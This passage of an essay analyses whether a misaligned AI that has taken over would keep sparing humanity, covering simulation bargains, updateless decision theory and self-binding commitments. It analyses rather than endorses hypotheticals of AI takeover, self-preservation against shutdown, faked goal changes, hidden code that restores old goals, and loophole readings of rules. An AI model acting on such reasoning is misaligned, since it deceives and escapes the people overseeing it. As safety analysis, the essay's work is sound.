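The chance of lasting protection is also lower if one small reason is not enough to justify preserving humanity. With 40 independent reasons, the chance that at least two will last is about 19 per cent, and for at least three it is less than 5 per cent.

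New reasons might replace old ones, as they did for the smallpox virus. Eubanks gives the example of someone who stores data on hard drives that each have an even chance of failing in any year. If the owner replaces every failed drive and adds one more each year, the data have about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But this calculation is valid only if the drives fail independently. If there is also a one in a million chance each year of a disaster that destroys them all, the data have at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years, and no chance of surviving for ever.

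### Which reasons would fail together

Many of the reasons in the letters would probably fail together, because they depend on the same facts. If the successor could model humans perfectly and recreate them at will, it would have little need for their knowledge or their work. It could also kill them and recreate them later if it discovered a use for them or met aliens who wanted to buy humans.

The reasons that involve unseen agents have a different weakness, which is that a successor could dismiss them all at once by adopting a policy of ignoring agents it could not detect. Simulators, hidden aliens and humans in other branches of the multiverse could matter to a successor that had no evidence of any of them. Ordinary evidence would remove fewer of these reasons, since proof that the successor lived in base reality would rule out the simulators but not the aliens.

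Another group of reasons depends on the successor's doubts about itself. If it rebuilt itself on a design it fully understood, it might stop worrying about traps in its code, misunderstood goals and faults that only humans could repair. Similarly, if it defeated or absorbed every other AI on Earth, it would no longer need a good reputation among them, and it might never build another AI that could threaten it.

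That makes roughly four groups. If they were independent and each had a 2 per cent chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 8 per cent, well below 55 per cent.

All the groups could still fail at once, because the successor weighs every reason against the same downsides of sparing people. If people came close to building a rival superintelligence, the danger of sparing them might suddenly outweigh all the benefits combined, even if no reason had weakened. If there were a one in a thousand chance of this each year, humans would have at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, however many reasons the successor had to keep them. The successor could remove most of that risk by keeping people away from powerful computers, which would take very little of its resources.

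## Whether a successor could bind itself before its reasons fade

A successor might foresee that its reasons to spare humanity will fade. While it still has them, it could make a self-binding commitment by changing its own goals or rules so that it would continue to spare people afterwards. Most of its reasons give it no motive to do this. If it keeps humans because they may have a hidden use, it will want to be free to kill them once it has looked and found none. A promise to spare them forever would give up the option value that made waiting attractive. A successor that needs human workers will likewise want to be free to replace them.

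A successor therefore gains from binding itself only if someone else will treat it better for doing so. That someone could be a simulator, a rival AI, or humans who can still switch it off.

### Why Matolcsi's AI must act before it learns

Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. To get its ten planets, an AI that has taken over must rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans, and it may interfere with them only as much as it must to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology. It must make this change before it makes itself much smarter, settles space on a large scale, or runs experiments that simulators would struggle to fake. The simulators give it the planets after checking that the change will hold for the AI and for everything it builds.

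With the payoffs from the earlier example and a credence of 90 per cent that the AI is in such a simulation, its options compare as follows:

| What the AI does | In base reality | In a simulation | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself, then learns more | Loses 1 planet | Gains 10 planets | Gains 8.9 planets |
| Learns more, then decides | Loses nothing | Gains nothing | 0 |
| Kills everyone at once | Loses nothing | Gains nothing | 0 |

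The AI would have to bind itself early, because its willingness to do so will fade as it explores space and becomes more confident that its world is real. Once it is sure, it would no longer want to rewrite its code, though a rewrite it had already made would still lead it to spare people. The simulators could not simply reward good behaviour up to that point, because an AI that meant to kill everyone as soon as it was sure would behave just as well until then.

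One commenter under Matolcsi's post extended the point to the AI's opinion of humans. The AI might conclude that people could never have built a friendly superintelligence, and therefore that none of their descendants are running simulations. But it would need evidence for that, such as how intelligent humans are, and it would have to bind itself before gathering the evidence. Another commenter, Habryka, objected that superintelligences bargaining with one another can take as long as they like to work things out. Whether he is right depends on whether an agent can still have a reason to keep a bargain once it knows that doing so will bring no benefit.

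### Paying after the outcome is known

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver would take him home for a reward, which the man can pay only once he is there. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert.

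In this problem, now called Parfit's hitchhiker, the man would do better if he tended to keep his promises even at a loss. Suppose his life is worth $1,000,000 to him and the reward is $1,000. Being trustworthy is worthwhile if it raises his chance of rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points, so the driver does not need to be very good at reading faces.

A hitchhiker who pays has had his life saved, whereas a successor in base reality that spares humanity gets nothing from simulators, then or later. Its position is closer to the one in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what you will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails, so paying now will only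 lose you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100).

Matolcsi's offer has the same structure. The coin toss corresponds to whether the successor's world is a simulation, the $100 to the Earth, and the $10,000 to ten planets elsewhere.

According to the wiki entry *updateless decision theory*, an agent following either of the two most common theories of rational choice would refuse to pay Omega after the toss, although it would have agreed to pay beforehand. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory judges it by what it is evidence for. An AI that followed either theory would have an incentive to modify itself in advance, which is inherently risky according to the entry.

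The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a theory that makes the modification unnecessary. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he treats an AI as a program, S, whose input X contains all its memories and observations. The world might be any of several larger programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, some of which run S as a part. For each possible output Y, the AI works out how all these programs would run if S responded to X with Y. It then chooses the Y with the highest value of

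Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

E₁ is a possible history of the first program, E₂ of the second, and so on. P_Y is the probability of that combination of histories if the output is Y, and U is how much the AI values the combination.

When an ordinary agent sees tails, it sets the probability of heads to zero. Dai's agent never does this, and it ignores a possible world only if its choice would make no difference there. In Nesov's game, the choice affects the heads world because Omega predicts it. If the AI starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so the AI pays even after seeing tails.

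This approach became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent can still learn. Dai shows that an updateless agent guessing the colours of balls drawn from an urn would base each guess on the balls it had already seen, because that is the best policy to choose at the start.

An updateless successor that began with 90 per cent credence in Matolcsi's simulators could keep sparing humanity even after becoming certain that its world was real. It would still judge the policy by its original credences, under which the policy was worth 8.9 planets, so it would keep its reason to spare humanity without any change to its code.

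The successor's original credences then matter a great deal. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about a third. Likewise, a successor that initially expected many simulators to reward extermination could follow its updateless policy forever and never spare anyone.

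### Whether it is rational to pay

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz criticises a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that people who follow such theories often end up richer, but denies that this makes their choices rational. When a predictor rewards people who leave $1,000 on the table, he thinks the rational choice is still to take the $1,000, though most people who do so miss out on a million. On this view, an agent can have a good reason to make itself irrational, but if it is still rational when the time comes to pay, it has no good reason to do so.

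In the comments under Matolcsi's post, Anthony DiGiovanni takes a similar position. He cares only about the real world, so once he knows which world is real, he sees no reason to give anything up for the others. Dai was puzzled that someone with this view would want to bind a later self who cares about the same things and knows more. DiGiovanni answered that the later self has different incentives because it knows more.

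Dai also wrote there that he no longer fully endorses his own theory, though he still thinks it is better than any other specific one he knows. He is even less willing to endorse building it into AIs. If the theory is stable, an AI built to use it would never decide to stop. That might help humans the AI already protects, but it would also preserve any mistake in the theory.

Human survival depends less on which decision theory is right than on which one the successor follows. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating these choices as cooperation with one's past self, and finds that the recommendations are the same. But a successor that updated in the ordinary way would have to bind itself early, whereas an updateless one could wait. Matolcsi thinks his critics are too confident that the first AI to take over will be updateless. He wants the survivors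 to run real simulations partly so that the offer also works on an AI that reasons more simply.

### Insurance between civilisations

The humans in Matolcsi's plan also have the hitchhiker's problem, because they would have to hand over the planets once they were safe. Greenblatt defends the payment as insurance. A civilisation about to build a superintelligence does not know whether it will keep control, so it could want to join a pool in which the civilisations that succeed pay the AIs that defeated the others to spare their makers. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, and each successful one contributes a millionth of its resources. The AI in each failed civilisation then gets about a billionth of a civilisation's resources, five times what it would lose by launching its space probes a year late. If only one in a million succeeds, the payment falls to a trillionth, which would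 not make up for even a month's delay.

Soares expects the premiums to be high because failures would be correlated. If building a friendly superintelligence is too hard for humans, it is probably too hard for most species like them, so the pool would have the least money when the most members needed it. In a separate exchange, he compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who applies for cancer insurance with a large tumour in his throat. Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at ten, before he started smoking. Soares thought this made the policy sound like a contract that is void if anyone reads the small print, and that competent civilisations would look for better insurance.

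Soares also rejects the idea that such bargains depend on a commitment made in ignorance. He would pay Parfit's driver without any prior commitment because, even at the cash machine in town, he would imagine not paying as dying in the desert. Greenblatt agrees about the underlying theory but finds that people understand it more easily when he talks about commitments. If Soares is right about how a capable successor would reason, the successor could keep the bargain however much it learned. Matolcsi's deadline would then matter only for less sophisticated AIs.

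Soares suggests that an agent offered a reward for ignoring some fact should accept if the reward is worth more than knowing the fact. In Matolcsi's example, knowing whether its world is real is worth a tenth of a planet to the AI on average, and the expected reward is nine planets, so the offer passes this test. It could fail if the AI thought the simulators were unlikely to exist, or if leaving people alone meant giving up far more than one planet.

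After discussing a bet with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that an AI should accept such a trade if the simulations were convincing enough. He still thinks the argument mostly comes down to a chance that the AI will sell humans to aliens.

### The danger of committing too early

A young AI that wanted Matolcsi's reward would have to make a decision that would bind it for a billion years while it still knew little. It might prefer to think first, but other agents may give it a reason to hurry, as Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). When two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other sees it in time. Agents that care only about consequences will adapt to commitments they know about, so each wants to commit first, but if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once,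 they crash.

Kokotajlo describes two AIs that, after some thought, change themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They meet many years later and, because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand, each takes the other for a bully and neither can back down from a war. Becoming updateless is risky in the same way, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. When Kokotajlo first learned about the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he could not make the decision binding.

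A successor that binds itself hastily could just as easily commit itself against humanity. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might make itself immune to blackmail. It might also stop itself from responding to tiny chances of enormous losses, so that nobody could extort resources from it with far-fetched threats. If it made these changes before considering simulators, it might ignore some of the offers that would have protected people.

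Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI could resist pressure from an unseen agent by making its own commitment before modelling that agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

### Making the change last

Even a successor that wanted to bind itself might not know how. Matolcsi acknowledges that it would basically have to solve the alignment problem on itself, which means finding a way to give an AI goals that stay as intended. He would let it take as long as it needs, and expects it to want a solution anyway before it builds anything smarter than itself. The successor would have some advantages over its makers, since it could read its own code and would not resist the change. But Matolcsi's rules also forbid it to become much smarter first, so it could not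 meet the terms if only a much smarter AI could solve the problem.

The successor would also be tempted to cheat, because the best outcome for its original goal is to convince others that it has changed and then change back. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that hides something like a computer virus near its code to restore its old goals later. In Matolcsi's example, cheating has the same payoffs as testing too early whether the world is a simulation, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1 per cent.

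An honest commitment could still fail over time. If the successor still wants only paperclips, a rule against harming humans is an obstacle to its goal, so the successor has an incentive to read the rule as narrowly as the wording allows. It might decide that "humans" means only beings with 21st-century genomes, which would exclude their distant descendants. The rule might also get lost when the successor redesigns itself. If each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the rule, the rule has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

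One way to avoid relying on a promise is to give up power. Matolcsi suggests this for an AI that cares only about its own survival or some limited task. It would build a second AI that shared human values but was bound to protect the first, then hand control to it. His simulators would guarantee the survival of an AI that did this, but would give one that kept control and spared people only a 50 per cent chance. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance it is in a simulation, and that in base reality it is certain to survive if it keeps control and has a 90 per cent chance if it hands over. Its overall chance of survival is then 55 per cent if it keeps control and spares people, and 99 per cent if it hands over.

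After the handover, nothing the first AI learned about simulators would matter, because it could not take control back. But the AI would first have to build something that shared human values, which its own makers had failed to do. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never agree to the handover, since it would give up almost everything it could turn into paperclips.

### When the goal itself changes

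A successor that came to value humans for their own sake would not look for loopholes. Miller and colleagues describe how an AI might come to value humans this way for purely strategic reasons. In their story, a paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but sees that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they would realise this. It therefore changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity and gives each of the three goals a third of the weight, because people it didn't care about would have good reason to fear it. It also simplifies its code so that people can check what it wants. By the time it is powerful enough, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips.

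The AI makes each change because it expects more paperclips as a result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its programmers leave it running if it cares only about paperclips, and an 80 per cent chance if it also cares about people. If left running, it can make 100 units of paperclips in the first case and 60 in the second. By its original standard, keeping its goal is worth an expected 10 units and changing it is worth 48. Pretending to change would be worth 80 if nobody noticed. If the programmers would switch off an AI they caught pretending, a real change is better only if they would catch it more than 40 per cent of the time.

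Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goals. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably not change its goals, so this route is much less useful against a successor that is already secure. For humans to benefit, the AI would have to change while they could still inspect it and switch it off, whereas Matolcsi's AI binds itself after it has taken over.

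An AI that has changed its goals once may do so again. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by agreeing to value both equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new standards the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser thought each change worthwhile when it agreed to it, but it now hates paperclips. A concern for humans could disappear in the same way, especially if many AIs were competing to survive and each gained a slight advantage by giving more weight to whatever impressed its rivals.

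The AI could guard against this by making itself strongly averse to any change that would be worse by the standards of an earlier goal. If it added such an aversion every time its goals changed, it would accept a new goal only if the change was better by the standards of all its previous goals. This would protect its concern for humans along with its concern for paperclips. But it might still discover that a goal made no sense. An AI built to maximise the number of souls in heaven, for example, would do so if it found that there was no heaven. An AI that valued humans could face a similar crisis in deciding which of their altered descendants or digital copies were human.

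### Whether the protection is still instrumental

Suppose the farmer who needed a sheepdog took a pill that made him love the dog, because a dog works better for someone who loves it. He would keep feeding the dog after he sold the sheep. He took the pill for an instrumental reason, but it gave him a final reason to feed the dog.

A successor that changed its goals would be in the farmer's position. Its instrumental reason would have expired, but a stronger kind of reason would have replaced it. A successor that only added a rule to its code would have neither kind of reason once it knew there were no simulators. It would spare people only because the rule forced it to, and it might be glad if the rule failed.

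Only the updateless successor would still have an instrumental reason. It would spare humans because doing so was part of the policy that best served its goal across all the worlds it had once thought possible, not because it cared about them or had a rule to obey. An instrumental reason can therefore survive everything an agent learns about its own world, as long as the agent keeps giving weight to worlds it has ruled out. People who think only the real world matters will regard this as a mistake, and a successor that came to agree with them would lose this reason to spare humanity.

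### What a reprieve could buy

If no commitment holds, humans may still get some time. In the 2023 letter, Miller and the co-authors ask for extra centuries, suggest that people use them to work towards set goals, and offer to build machines that would search for ways humans could be valuable to the AI.

Even if the search failed, three centuries with a steady population of 8 billion would contain 30 billion lifetimes of 80 years.

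Whether the search could extend the reprieve depends on how fast humans find new uses for themselves and how fast the successor finds substitutes. Suppose that new uses turn up at random, λ of them a year on average, and that each lasts an average of s years before the successor can do without humans for that purpose. If any one use is enough to save humanity, the average time from the first use until humans have none left is

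(e^(λs) − 1)/λ

| New uses per century | Years until the successor has a substitute | Average time until humans have no use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 65 years |
| 10 | 50 | 1,500 years |
| 20 | 50 | 110,000 years |
| 20 | 5 | 9 years |

A faster search helps a great deal while substitutes are slow to arrive, but a successor that keeps improving will find substitutes sooner and sooner. It could also build the machines the letter offers itself, and might prefer to, because people free to build powerful thinking machines could build a rival.

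Humans might do better to spend the time trying to make the AI's reason to preserve them last, by persuading it to bind itself, change its goals or hand over power. They would have to start early, while the AI still needs their factories and fears being switched off, because they then have something to offer in return and may be able to check whether it has really changed. A few centuries after the AI has become secure, they would have to rely on its goodwill or on agents that neither side has ever seen.
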